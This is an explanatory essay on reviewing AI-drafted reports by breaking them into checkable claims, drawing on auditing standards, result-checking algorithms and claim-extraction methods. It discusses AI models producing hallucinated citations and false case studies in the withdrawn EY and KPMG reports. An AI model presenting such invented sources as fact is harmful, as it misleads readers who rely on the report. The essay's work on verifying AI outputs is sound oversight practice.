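# Turning the Review of AI Outputs into Specific, Checkable Claims

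## What makes a claim about an AI output checkable?

Companies now give AI systems a lot of routine analytical work, such as summarising contracts, reconciling accounts and drafting quarterly figures. Many of these systems are agents, which are AI models that open files, run calculations and write documents over many steps without a person directing each one. Someone still has to decide whether the result is fit to use, and that person, or a second AI model doing the same job, is usually told something like "review this report".

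Asking someone to review an AI output doesn't give them a definite task. They could reread the prose, add up a column, rebuild the whole analysis from the source files, or skim for ten minutes and sign, and any of these would pass for a review. Reviewers therefore can't tell when they have finished, and two careful reviewers can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake, because they looked at different things.

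The alternative is to give the reviewer a list of checkable claims. A checkable claim is a statement about an output that specifies what to compare, what to compare it with, and how much difference to allow, so that whoever checks it can mark it as pass, fail or cannot determine. For example, "The line items sum to the stated total" is a checkable claim about a financial table, where each line item is a single labelled figure. "The report is accurate" is not checkable because it doesn't specify what to compare or what to compare it with.

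### An invented quarterly report

Accountants describe a company in three main financial statements. The income statement shows what the company earned and spent over a period, such as a quarter. The balance sheet shows what it owns and owes on a single date. The cash flow statement shows the money that came in and went out over the period. Net cash flow can differ a lot from profit because customers often pay months after a sale.

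Suppose an AI agent has drafted part of an income statement for an invented company that sells through three regions and a website. Working from the company's ledgers, the records in which it logs its transactions, the agent reports these figures for the quarter:

| Line item | Thousands of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue, North | 4,210 |
| Revenue, South | 3,185 |
| Revenue, West | 2,640 |
| Revenue, Online | 1,975 |
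| Total revenue | 12,010 |
| Cost of sales | 7,206 |
| Gross profit | 4,804 |
| Operating expenses | 3,102 |
| Operating profit | 1,720 |

Under the table the agent adds that revenue shows "8% growth" on 11,120 a year earlier.

Revenue is the value of what the company sold. Cost of sales is what it spent to make or buy those goods, and gross profit is revenue minus cost of sales. Operating expenses are the costs of running the business that aren't tied to any particular sale, such as office rent and head-office salaries. Operating profit is gross profit minus operating expenses.

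### The parts of a claim

In the claim that the four revenue lines sum to the stated total, the item in the output is the total, 12,010, the relation is equality, and the reference is the sum of the four lines. The reference is whatever the checker compares the item with. Other claims use different relations, such as that one figure must not exceed another, a name must appear on a list, or a source must support a sentence.

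A reference can be inside the output, as this one is, or outside it, in a ledger or last year's accounts. The choice matters because if a checker compares the North figure with a spreadsheet the agent built, agreement shows only that the agent copied its own number correctly.

The claim also needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. The agent's figures are in whole thousands, so rounding may have moved each revenue line by up to 0.5. Across four lines that adds up to 2, and rounding the total separately can add another 0.5, for a maximum of 2.5. Since every figure is a whole number, rounding can explain a gap of 1 or 2, but a gap of 3 or more means something is wrong. Whoever writes the claim should set the tolerance before anyone adds up the lines, because a reviewer who sees the gap first can nearly always think of a tolerance that covers it.

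The procedure is the set of steps the checker follows. Checking the revenue total takes a single addition and a few seconds, whereas the agent had to work through a quarter's sales records to produce the numbers. Other checks need their steps stated explicitly. "Confirm the North figure" could mean matching it to the ledger, matching it to bank receipts or telephoning the regional manager, and these might give different answers.

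Finally, the checker needs a third verdict besides pass and fail, "cannot determine", for when the reference is missing or unreadable. A checker who must answer yes or no about a ledger that won't open will guess, and readers won't be able to tell that guess from a finding. "Cannot determine" records that the claim is unsettled and that somebody needs to get a readable copy of the ledger.

Five common instructions, rewritten for the invented report:

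| Vague instruction | Checkable claim | Reference and procedure | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Make sure the numbers add up" | The four revenue lines sum to 12,010 | The lines themselves; add them | 2 |
| "Check the profit" | Gross profit equals total revenue less cost of sales | The two figures above it; subtract | 1 |
| "Does the growth look right?" | Total revenue is 8% above that of the same quarter last year | Last year's published accounts; confirm the 11,120, then divide | Half a percentage point |
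| "Check it against the books" | Cost of sales matches the quarter's total in the cost-of-sales account | The company's general ledger; look up the account | None, after rounding to thousands |
| "Make sure nothing is missing" | The agent read every sales ledger that the company keeps | The finance department's list of ledgers; compare it with the agent's log of opened files | None |

Rewriting a claim to make it checkable still takes judgement. Someone had to decide to measure growth against last year's published accounts rather than the budget. But they make that decision once, when they write the claim, and anyone who disagrees can see it and object. In an ordinary review, the reviewer makes the same choice in their head and usually leaves no record of it.

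### How auditors test "presented fairly"

Auditors faced this difficulty long before AI. An audit ends in an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are "presented fairly", but auditors cannot test fairness directly. *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, addresses this problem. It is issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Managers who present their statements as fair also make many narrower assertions, explicitly or implicitly, and an auditor can collect evidence for or against each one. The standard sorts these assertions into five kinds.

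Existence or occurrence means that the assets and liabilities exist at the given date and that the recorded transactions took place in the period. For the invented report, an example is that every sale in the North figure has a delivery note dated within the quarter. Completeness means that everything that belongs in the statements is in them, for example that every sales ledger feeds one of the four revenue lines. Checking the two requires working in opposite directions. A checker who starts from the recorded sales and looks for delivery notes can catch a sale that never happened, but will miss any sale that was left out of the records.

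Valuation or allocation is about amounts. One such claim is that the Online figure of 1,975 equals the quarter's web orders less refunds. Presentation and disclosure is about whether the company has classified, described and disclosed things properly. For example, if company policy puts warehouse wages under cost of sales, the 3,102 of operating expenses should not include them.

Rights and obligations fits the example least well because it concerns whether the company holds or controls the rights to its assets and whether the liabilities are its own, and the agent's table lists neither. The closest claim is that the company still owns the unpaid invoices from West customers and has not sold them to a finance firm for quick cash.

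The standard also lists procedures for gathering evidence, and several apply directly to reviewing AI outputs. Recalculation is checking the arithmetic. Inspection is examining a document or physical asset. Confirmation is a written reply that the auditor receives directly from an outside party. Reperformance is independently repeating a procedure that company staff performed. The list also includes inquiry, which is asking knowledgeable people, but the PCAOB does not accept the word of company personnel as sufficient evidence by itself. Asking an agent whether its figures are right seems to be the closest equivalent, and there is no obvious reason to give its answer more weight than an employee's.

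Auditors may use a different set of assertions, as long as it lets them identify the types of misstatement that could occur and respond to the risks. Reviewers of AI outputs need the same freedom, because a research report with footnotes can go wrong in ways the five kinds were not designed for. A cited source may not exist, or it may be about something else.

### Two withdrawn reports

EY Canada withdrew a report in May 2026 and KPMG withdrew one in June, each over apparent hallucinations, the false statements that AI models produce as if they were fact. PwC had a similar case by late July (The Irish Times, *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations*, 2026). All three are members of the "Big Four", the largest accounting and consulting firms. The reports were marketing publications, not audited accounts.

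EY Canada withdrew *Points of Attack*, its report on loyalty-programme fraud, after GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented citations, published its investigation *Chasing the Hallucinations*. On page 4, the report valued the global market in loyalty points at $200 billion and stated that 30–50% of points go unused. On page 10, it gave $200 billion as the value of the unredeemed points alone. BIIA's *EY removes loyalty rewards study after AI hallucinations found*, a reprinted news story, and Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'* both describe this contradiction.

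Checking one claim would have exposed the error: the value of unused points on page 10 is 30–50% of the market value on page 4. Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager, gives the arithmetic in an August 2026 article in the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA. If the market is worth $200 billion, 30–50% of it is $60–100 billion, at most half the page 10 figure. Conversely, $200 billion of unused points implies a market of $400 billion if half go unused, or about $667 billion if 30% do. The checker needs no outside source or knowledge of loyalty schemes.

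The check would have failed, but a failure doesn't establish which number is wrong, and may not even establish that either is. *Reinforce loyalty program safeguards* (Regen, Handa and Galletto), EY Canada's web page for the report, described the programmes as holding "more than $200 billion in unredeemed value" and added that 30–50% of those points go unused. On a charitable reading, "unredeemed" points are the balances customers still hold, "unused" points are the part they will never spend, and the $200 billion "market" was the unredeemed balance all along. If so, the report should have defined its terms, and the failed check would have prompted someone to ask for a definition. The PCAOB similarly requires auditors who find conflicting evidence to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict.

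Reports differ on how many citations in the EY report were bad, and "bad citation" is a vague term until somebody defines it. Computing reports that GPTZero found 16 of the 27 sources to be fabricated, misattributed or linked to broken pages. That is 59%, which agrees with Ghani's "up to 60%". Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors* puts GPTZero's figure at more than 70%, which would mean at least 19 sources.

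KPMG's report *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, published in October 2025, described how companies around the world were using AI agents. GPTZero checked the report's 45 citations in a second investigation titled *Chasing the Hallucinations*, and Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations* also attributes the count to GPTZero. Five citations pointed accurately to a real source, 28 pointed to a real source but had a paraphrased title or a made-up component, and GPTZero labeled the other 12 "Unable to determine" because they were too vague to match with confidence.

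The Financial Times verified the errors in an article that Swissinfo published as *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. Its reporters also contacted the organisations in the case studies. The bank UBS called the passage about its AI agents "factually incorrect", and Swiss Federal Railways called the passage about its own agents "not accurate".

The claim to check here is that the cited source describes the named organisation using AI agents for the stated tasks. This is false for the East Japan Railway Company, where the source is a 2019 press release that does not mention AI. It is also false for NHS Greater Manchester, where KPMG described agents that triage patients but cited a release about a lung cancer tool. A reviewer has to read the source rather than search it for the word "agents", because the word can refer to people, as GPTZero found in the source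 for the Dutch telecoms company KPN.

Checking that a cited source exists as described is easier than checking that it supports the text. GPTZero labelled the citations on both points, and the labels often differed. Of the five citations that it accepted as real, only one fully supported the surrounding text, two gave partial support and two gave none, so a reviewer who checked only for existence would have passed two unsupported case studies. Six of the 16 that it classed as outright hallucinations, because of wrong titles, authors or dates, led to a source that supported the case study.

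A figure can't be checked against its source if the source isn't clearly identified. The KPMG report, for example, credits "KPMG research" for the statement that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority. KPMG's *2025 CEO Outlook* (2025), from the same month, puts the figure at 71%. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* presents this as KPMG contradicting its own data, but GPTZero was more careful and allowed that there may be a plausible explanation. "KPMG research" could be a different survey. Until KPMG identifies it, the right verdict is "cannot determine".

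It is less clear how the errors got through. Ghani thinks it almost impossible that such reports went out with no review, and more likely that a "vague review" missed the problems. GPTZero's investigators suspect that no human at KPMG checked the citations, the claims or the sources. Neither side offers evidence from inside the firm, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists even the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. The difference matters because a list of specific claims can improve a weak review but can't help if nobody reviews the report. KPMG's spokesman told the Financial Times that the firm expects staff to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". An employee following that instruction would still have had to work out what to compare with what.

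## Why can a result be confirmed without redoing the work?

Multiplying 89 by 97 to confirm that they make 8,633 takes a few seconds. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes longer, because the obvious method is to try each prime number in turn, and 23 of them fail before 89 works. The gap widens quickly as the numbers get longer. For the very large numbers used in encryption, *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that checking a proposed answer still takes a split second, while finding one is practically impossible.

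Computer scientists put a problem in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, however long it takes to find. Totalling the revenue lines in the invented report is also quick, but a quick check can prove very little. Multiplying the factors shows whether the whole answer is right, while adding the lines shows only that they agree with the total, and all four could still be wrong.

### Programs that supply their own evidence

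Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan started the theory of result checking in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). They wanted a user to be able to trust one answer from a program without first proving the whole program correct. As McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues summarise the definition in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), a checker is a second program that receives the same input and may run the first program as a subroutine. With high probability, it must accept if the first program is right on every input and reject if the program's answer to this particular input is wrong. If the answer is right but the program fails on other inputs, the checker may do either. The checker uses only inputs and outputs, as *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) notes, so it also works on a program whose code nobody can read.

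The checker changes the input, because running the program again on the same input would only repeat the bug. Suppose a program adds most pairs of numbers correctly but gets a few wrong. To test its answer for 4,210 + 3,185, the checker picks a random number, say 517, adds it to the first figure and subtracts it from the second. The program now has to add 4,727 and 2,668, and the total should still be 7,395. A bug that affects only a few pairs is unlikely to affect both of these. This method works only when errors are rare and scattered, and an AI model that has misread a ledger may misread it however someone words the question. Reruns also take time, and *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) points out that a checker of this type can take longer than the original work.

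McConnell and colleagues call for certifying algorithms, which return each answer with a witness, or evidence that the answer is correct. A simple checker examines the two together. For example, to give the largest number that divides both 84 and 60, an ordinary program returns only 12, while a certifying one also returns the equation 12 = 3 × 60 − 2 × 84. Any number that divides both 60 and 84 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 12, so no common divisor can be larger than 12. The checker only has to confirm that the equation is correct and that 12 divides both numbers.

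Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher came to this idea through a bug. From 1991, their software library, LEDA, included a test for whether a network of points and lines could be drawn on paper with no lines crossing. The published method was correct, but the code implementing it was wrong. In 1993 a researcher sent them a drawing of a network that the program had declared impossible to draw, and they needed some days to find the mistake. They then changed the program so that "yes" comes with a layout and "no" comes with a piece of the network that has one of two undrawable patterns. To check a "no", a user has to understand the short proof that the pattern is undrawable, but not the much harder theorem that every undrawable network contains one of the two.

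Producing evidence for a result takes extra computation, but it makes the result easier to check. For this drawing test, certification makes the program two to ten times slower, and for some other problems the slowdown was greater even with the best certifying method known in 2010. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) describes a computationally intensive search that produced a 27-gigabyte log of about 70 million steps. A separate program used the log to recheck the result in just over six hours, without repeating the search.

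An AI agent can supply evidence too. With the North figure of 4,210, it can give the ledger, the account, the dates and the number of rows it added up, so that a checker can go straight to the entries. The checker should read them in the company's own ledger and not rely on the agent's quotation. The PCAOB similarly treats evidence that an auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.

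In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) predicts that documents of all kinds will come with checklists that AI models have verified, much as mathematicians now verify AI-written proofs with the proof checker Lean. The checklists are less strict than Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. One of Cunningham's sample entries is "Factual claims are accurate", which is no easier to check than "The report is accurate".

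### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Some checks need no evidence from the program. The standard example is matrix multiplication, where a matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To compute each entry in the product of matrices A and B, a program takes one row of A and one column of B, multiplies their corresponding numbers and adds the results. If both matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the product has a million entries and each takes 1,000 multiplications, so recomputing the product this way takes a billion multiplications.

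In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check whether a table C is the product of two tables, A and B, without multiplying A by B again. The checker tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes the results as a column of zeros and ones, called x. It multiplies B by x, then multiplies A by the result. Separately, it multiplies C by x. If C is A times B, the two final columns must match for any x. Multiplying a table by a column takes a million multiplications, and each trial does this three times, for a total of about three million.

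Here is a case small enough to follow by hand. A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose a program returns 51 instead of 50. Two coins can fall in four ways:

| Coins (x) | A times (B times x) | C times x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Match |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Match |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Mismatch |
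| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Mismatch |

The trial misses an error in C at most half the time. If C is wrong, subtracting it from the true product leaves at least one nonzero entry. If the checker tosses the coin for that entry's position last, the earlier tosses have already fixed the sum for the rest of its row. The sum stays the same if the last coin gives zero and changes if it gives one. At most one of these outcomes can make the sum exactly zero, which is the only way the error in that row can stay hidden.

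If the coins are flipped again for each trial, the probability that all twenty trials miss a wrong product is at most 1 in 1,048,576. The twenty trials take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed to recompute the product. Spot checks are far less effective, because with the multiplications used in one trial, a reviewer could recompute only 3,000 of the million entries, and would have a 0.3% chance of finding a single wrong one. The guarantee for the trials holds however the errors arose, provided that whoever produced C couldn't see the coin flips in advance.

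*Communication Efficient Checking of Big Data Operations* (Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders, 2017) applies a similar idea to totals by category, such as revenue by region, in datasets spread over many machines. The checker puts the categories into random groups, adds up the raw records in each group and compares the sums with the reported totals. It never rejects correct totals, but it can miss errors. For the invented report, one draw might put North with West (6,850) and South with Online (5,160). If the agent had credited a North sale to South, both groups' totals would disagree with the records. If it had credited the sale to West, both would still match, and a new draw would be needed to find the error. With two groups, an error like this goes undetected in half of all draws. Using more groups or more draws makes that less likely.

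### Two records of the same fact

Most quick checks on business data don't rely on randomness, because companies record many facts more than once. In double-entry bookkeeping, this repetition is deliberate. The bookkeeper enters every transaction as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. Roughly, the debit shows where value went and the credit shows where it came from.

Suppose a company with new books bills a customer $800 for repairs, receives $500 of it, and pays $300 in rent. The bill is a debit to unpaid invoices and a credit to revenue. The customer's payment is a debit to the bank account and a credit to unpaid invoices, and the rent is a debit to rent and a credit to the bank account. A trial balance lists what remains in each account:

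| Account | Debit ($) | Credit ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 200 | |
| Unpaid invoices | 300 | |
| Rent | 300 | |
| Revenue | | 800 |
| Total | 800 | 800 |

If the bookkeeper had typed the rent debit as $30, the debits would come to $530 and the totals would disagree. Anyone can spot that without seeing a single receipt. But each of the following mistakes leaves both totals at $800:

| Error | Example | Why the totals still agree |
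|---|---|---|
| Omission | Nobody enters the rent payment | The debit and the credit are both missing, so the bank shows $500 and rent shows nothing |
| Offsetting errors | Someone overstates rent by $100 and understates the bank balance by $100 | Both mistakes are in the debit column and cancel |
| Wrong account | The rent goes under office equipment | The debit is the right size and in the right column |
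| Wrong original amount | The bookkeeper reads the rent bill as $200 | The same wrong number goes into both accounts |

A trial balance tests only whether debits equal credits, and they still do after any of these mistakes. Repeating Freivalds' check gives a new chance of finding an error, because each run uses new random coin tosses. Repeating a trial balance just adds up the same columns in the same way, so it will miss any error it missed the first time.

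Redundancy also helps only to the extent that the two records are independent. When accounting software creates the credit automatically from the debit, their agreement shows that the software works, not that the amount is right. If an AI agent invents a sale and enters it on both sides, the books will still balance. The bank's statement is a better second record because the company didn't write it, and the PCAOB generally regards evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company. The statement would show $200 in the account, which would expose the omitted rent, the misread bill and the offsetting errors, because each leaves a different bank balance in the company's books. It wouldn't reveal rent recorded as office equipment, and finding that error requires checking the bill.

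### What a passed check rules out

A condition is necessary if every correct output meets it, and sufficient if only correct outputs do. Equal totals in a trial balance are necessary but not sufficient. The equation for 84 and 60, together with the fact that 12 divides both, is sufficient.

If a result fails a necessary check, something is wrong, though the fault may be in the reference or the wording of the claim, as the argument over EY Canada's "unredeemed" points showed. Passing rules out only the errors that the check would have caught. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) gives the example of a sorting program. A quick check is that the output is in order and has the same length as the input. A program that receives 3, 1, 2 and returns 1, 2, 2 passes this check even though it has lost the 3.

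Casting out nines, a check on multiplication that McConnell and colleagues trace to al-Khwarizmi's book on algebra, also misses some wrong answers. The checker adds up the digits of each number until one digit is left. For 23 × 47, that gives 5 and 2, whose product is 10, which reduces to 1. The correct answer, 1,081, also reduces to 1. The wrong answer 1,801 passes the check too, because swapping digits doesn't change their sum. The method amounts to comparing remainders after division by nine, but other divisors also work. Dividing by seven catches this error, since the remainder should be 3 and 1,801 leaves 2. A checker who picks the divisor at random from a large enough set of primes will catch any wrong product with high probability.

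The difference between a necessary check and a sufficient one matters more when people let an AI system retry until it passes. If the check is sufficient, retrying is an excellent way to use an unreliable system. Suppose instead that the check is only necessary, and that an agent gets 60% of its attempts right, makes a mistake the check catches in 30%, and makes one it misses in the other 10%. Retrying until the check passes then gives a correct result in 60 cases out of 70, or about 86%. More retries won't improve on that, because the check misses all the errors that remain.

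### Recalculation and reperformance

Auditors distinguish recalculation from reperformance partly by how far back the check goes. Suppose the agent supports its North figure with monthly totals of 1,380, 1,395 and 1,435. An auditor who adds them to get 4,210 is recalculating, and takes the monthly totals as given. To reperform the work, the auditor goes back to the sales ledger, applies the company's rule that a sale belongs to the quarter in which the goods leave the warehouse, and recomputes the figure. If the agent had sorted sales by invoice date instead, its monthly totals would still add up to its North figure, and only reperformance would reveal the problem.

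Reperformance also has limits. A checker cannot detect errors that entered the data before the calculation began, as Hübschle-Schneider and Sanders say of their own method. Likewise, an auditor who rebuilds the North figure from an incomplete ledger will get the same answer as the agent. The PCAOB therefore expects auditors who rely on information from the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. The work must also be independent, because a second run of the same AI model on the same files may well sort the sales by invoice date again.

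Auditors often reperform work selectively because it can take as much effort as the original. The PCAOB lets them test every item, choose particular ones such as the largest, or take a sample, and it mentions automation as one reason to test everything. That suggests recalculating every total in an AI-written report, since a program can do so with little effort, and saving reperformance for the figures where a mistake would do the most harm. However, an auditor who reperforms the work for only the ten largest sales can't project the result onto the rest.

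### Where checking is no cheaper

In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that many tasks are easier to check than to do. One of his examples is a Sudoku puzzle, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. This example is sound because the rules of the puzzle are enough to check a solution. His example of a website like Instagram is weaker. Engineers take years to build one, and Wei thinks any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. A layperson can see that the pages load, but not that the site loses one message in a thousand or stores passwords carelessly.

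Web links raise the same difficulty. Clicking one confirms only that the page exists, which was not enough to verify the KPMG citations. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) nonetheless lists web search among the tasks that are easy to verify, since anyone can click a link to see whether it is real.

Wei also gives cases where checking a result takes as much work as producing it, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. He adds that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for code. The finance department's list of ledgers is also an answer key. Someone has to compile it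 and keep it current, which is worth the effort for a quarterly report but may not be for a one-off.

*my ai model delta compared to christiano*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the generalisation that checking is easier than solving. People who believe it often have NP problems in mind, and NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The post argues that most practical problems are outside this class. For example, someone choosing a fridge can't write down a test that only the best fridge for them would pass. The objection is fair but limited, because the shopper can still check that a fridge fits the kitchen and costs less than $900. A suitable fridge must meet both conditions, which are easy to check and may rule out most of the fridges in the shop.

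A forecast is even harder to confirm. If the agent's report gives a 70% chance of revenue beating the budget next quarter, the agent can write that in seconds, but nobody can compare it with the result for three months. Even then, one result is weak evidence, because events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance still fail to happen three times in ten. It takes roughly 25 forecasts, or more than six years of quarters, to distinguish an agent that is right 70% of the time from one that is right half the time. Redoing the work doesn't help much either, because a second analyst who reaches the same 70% may simply share the agent's assumption about demand.

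A reviewer can still check parts of the forecast today, such as whether it starts from the latest accounts and whether the agent applied the growth rate it stated, but a forecast that passes those checks can still be poor. Ordinary accounts contain forecasts too. When a company reports what its unpaid invoices are worth, it has to estimate how many customers will never pay. A checker can confirm the arithmetic in a minute, but has to wait to see which customers pay before knowing whether the estimate was right.

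## How is a draft broken into separate claims?

Each figure in a table already stands alone, so turning it into a claim takes little work. Commentary takes more, because one sentence can combine several facts with an opinion and a theory about causes. Suppose the agent writes this below its income statement:

> In an encouraging quarter, revenue grew 8% to $12.0 million while margin held at 40%, and the cut in delivery charges lifted Online past $2 million.

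Much of this sentence is right but one part is wrong, so neither "true" nor "false" is a good verdict on the whole. Decomposition breaks the sentence into claims that a checker can settle one at a time.

Long answers from language models often mix supported and unsupported statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) address this in *FACTSCORE* by breaking a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. The score is the percentage of these facts that a reliable source supports.

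FActScore also produces many statements that nobody needs to check. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) found that it produced about 23 claims per text on average, including trivial ones such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". VeriScore, a 2024 method that extracts only verifiable statements, produced about eight.

### From a sentence to a list of claims

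VeriScore does everything in a single request to a language model. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, Microsoft Research, 2025) presents Claimify, which uses a separate request for each of three stages. Claimify takes one sentence at a time, together with the question the text answers and some neighbouring sentences.

The selection stage removes whatever nobody could verify. The model can discard each sentence, keep all of it, or rewrite it so that only the verifiable parts remain. It should remove "In an encouraging quarter" from the agent's sentence because that phrase is an opinion.

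In the disambiguation stage, the model looks for wording with more than one reading. It may be unclear what "they" or "next year" refers to, or the grammar may be ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies or one field at each. The model has to decide whether readers who saw the context would probably agree on a reading.

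In the agent's sentence, "margin" could mean gross or operating margin. A reader can tell which from the table, where gross profit is 40% of revenue and operating profit is only about 14%. "Delivery charges" could mean what customers pay the company or what the company pays its couriers. Suppose a later paragraph of the draft mentions cheaper delivery for web customers. Most readers would then take the phrase to mean what customers pay.

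When the context doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify discards the whole sentence, even the clear parts. This happened to at most 5.4% of sentences with any model tested. A reviewer of a financial report would do better to keep the clear parts and ask the agent about the rest. Otherwise, revenue figures would go unchecked because the same sentence included an unclear statement about couriers.

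In the decomposition stage, the model splits the sentence into claims and adds the context each one needs to make sense alone, such as names, dates and units. Claimify puts the words it infers in square brackets because they are less reliable than the writer's own. In the table below, italics mark the added words.

| | Claim | Where to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total revenue *for the quarter* was $12.0 million | Income statement: 12,010 | Pass |
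| 2 | Total revenue was 8% higher *than in the same quarter last year* | Last year's published accounts | Pass, if they confirm the 11,120 |
| 3 | *Gross* margin *for the quarter* was 40% | Income statement: 4,804 divided by 12,010 | Pass |
| 4 | *Gross* margin was also 40% *in the same quarter last year* | Last year's published accounts | Not yet checked |
| 5 | The company cut the delivery charges *that web customers pay* | Dated price lists from the website | Not yet checked |
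| 6 | Online revenue *for the quarter* was more than $2 million | Income statement: 1,975 | Fail |
| 7 | Online revenue was no more than $2 million *in the same quarter last year* | Last year's web orders | Not yet checked |
| 8 | The cut in delivery charges caused Online revenue to rise | No single record | Probably "cannot determine" |

Claim 6 fails because 1,975 rounds to $2.0 million but doesn't exceed it. Claims 4 and 7 are easy to miss because each comes from a single word. "Held" implies that the margin was the same before, and "past" implies that Online revenue used to be lower.

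Deciding when to stop splitting is hard. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim for each state, but could be split further into claims such as "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They therefore don't grade methods on how small the claims are. It is practical for a reviewer to stop when one comparison with one reference settles the claim. Claims 1 and 2 need different references, so they should be separate. Splitting claim 1 into "the company had revenue" and "the revenue was $12.0 million" would add a check but no information.

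### Checking that nothing was dropped

If the model had returned only claims 1, 2 and 3, all three would pass and a reader would conclude that the sentence was fine, even though the extraction had left out its one known error. A list of claims therefore needs to be checked for omissions against the text it came from.

Metropolitansky and Larson use element-level coverage to measure how well extracted claims capture the information in a sentence. They break the sentence into elements of information, label each one as verifiable or not, and check whether the extracted claims include it. Their example is "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". One method extracts "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes". Another extracts the 50 stars and the 13 stripes as two claims. The first method includes the opinion but omits both numbers. A cruder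 measure would rate the methods equally because both identified the sentence as containing something verifiable.

They tested four extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. These are the results with GPT-4o as the model:

| Method | Claims that follow from the source text | Verifiable elements covered | Unverifiable elements wrongly stated as claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.2% |
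| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 3.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 73.8% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 80.5% |

VeriScore rarely misrepresents the text, but it loses almost half of what a checker could verify. DnD, which splits a sentence and restores its context in one request, loses the least, but one in nine of its claims doesn't follow from the text, so a checker could report an error that the writer never made. Claimify has the best balance, though it still drops about one verifiable element in eight. GPT-4o also graded the results in this table. When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed a sample of 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97% of its coverage labels.

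Selection contributes most to Claimify's coverage. Removing that stage lowered the overall coverage score from 83.7 to 54.4, while removing disambiguation lowered it to 75.9.

A reviewer can apply the same test by hand. They cross out each phrase in the agent's sentence that the list of claims covers, and whatever remains should be opinion. Here only "In an encouraging quarter" is left.

An extracted claim can also lose the context that gave it its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the extracted claim is only "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find evidence that he opposes AI regulation and mark the claim false. To test for lost context, Metropolitansky and Larson add all the available context to a claim and search for evidence again. For about a fifth of Claimify's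 claims, the longer version led to a different verdict or showed that the original evidence was about something else. The other three methods did only slightly worse.

Missing dates are especially hard to catch. Claimify may accept "The unemployment rate decreased in California" because no phrase in it has two meanings, but nobody can check the claim without knowing the period. "Revenue grew 8%" has the same problem because it doesn't give a starting point.

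### Figures as records with fixed fields

For numbers, a reviewer can prevent such omissions by storing each claim as a record with fixed fields, where a missing date shows up as a blank. Agentic FinSearch's *XBRL Validation Pipeline* is an example. Agentic FinSearch is an AI agent from the FinGPT project that answers financial questions, and the pipeline compares figures in its answers with company filings. The filings are in XBRL, a machine-readable format that tags each figure with its meaning, period and unit. Each claim gets six fields, shown here for the revenue in claim 6:

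| Field | What it records | For claim 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The company | The invented company |
| Concept | The accounting term, from a standard list | Revenue |
| Period | The date or span of time | This quarter |
| Unit | The currency and scale | Millions of dollars |
| Context | The part of the business | Online |
| Value | The number | More than 2 |

The agent picks the concept from the official US list of accounting tags, which stops it from inventing one. The context field matters as much as the value, because if it were blank, a program might compare the Online claim with total revenue and pass it.

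Next, the pipeline looks up the corresponding figure and returns one of four verdicts. "Verified", "Mismatch" and "Skipped" correspond to pass, fail and cannot determine, while "Not Applicable" means that the measure doesn't exist for that company. The permitted difference is 0.01% of the filed figure or 0.005, whichever is larger. This limit is too strict for rounded commentary. The agent's $12.0 million is a fair rounding of 12,010 thousand, but it differs by about 0.08%, so the claim would fail.

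The working version of the pipeline holds only the 2023 annual filings of Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, and marks claims about other companies or periods as "Skipped". It would therefore skip the documentation's own example, a claim about Apple's gross profit in the third quarter of 2024.

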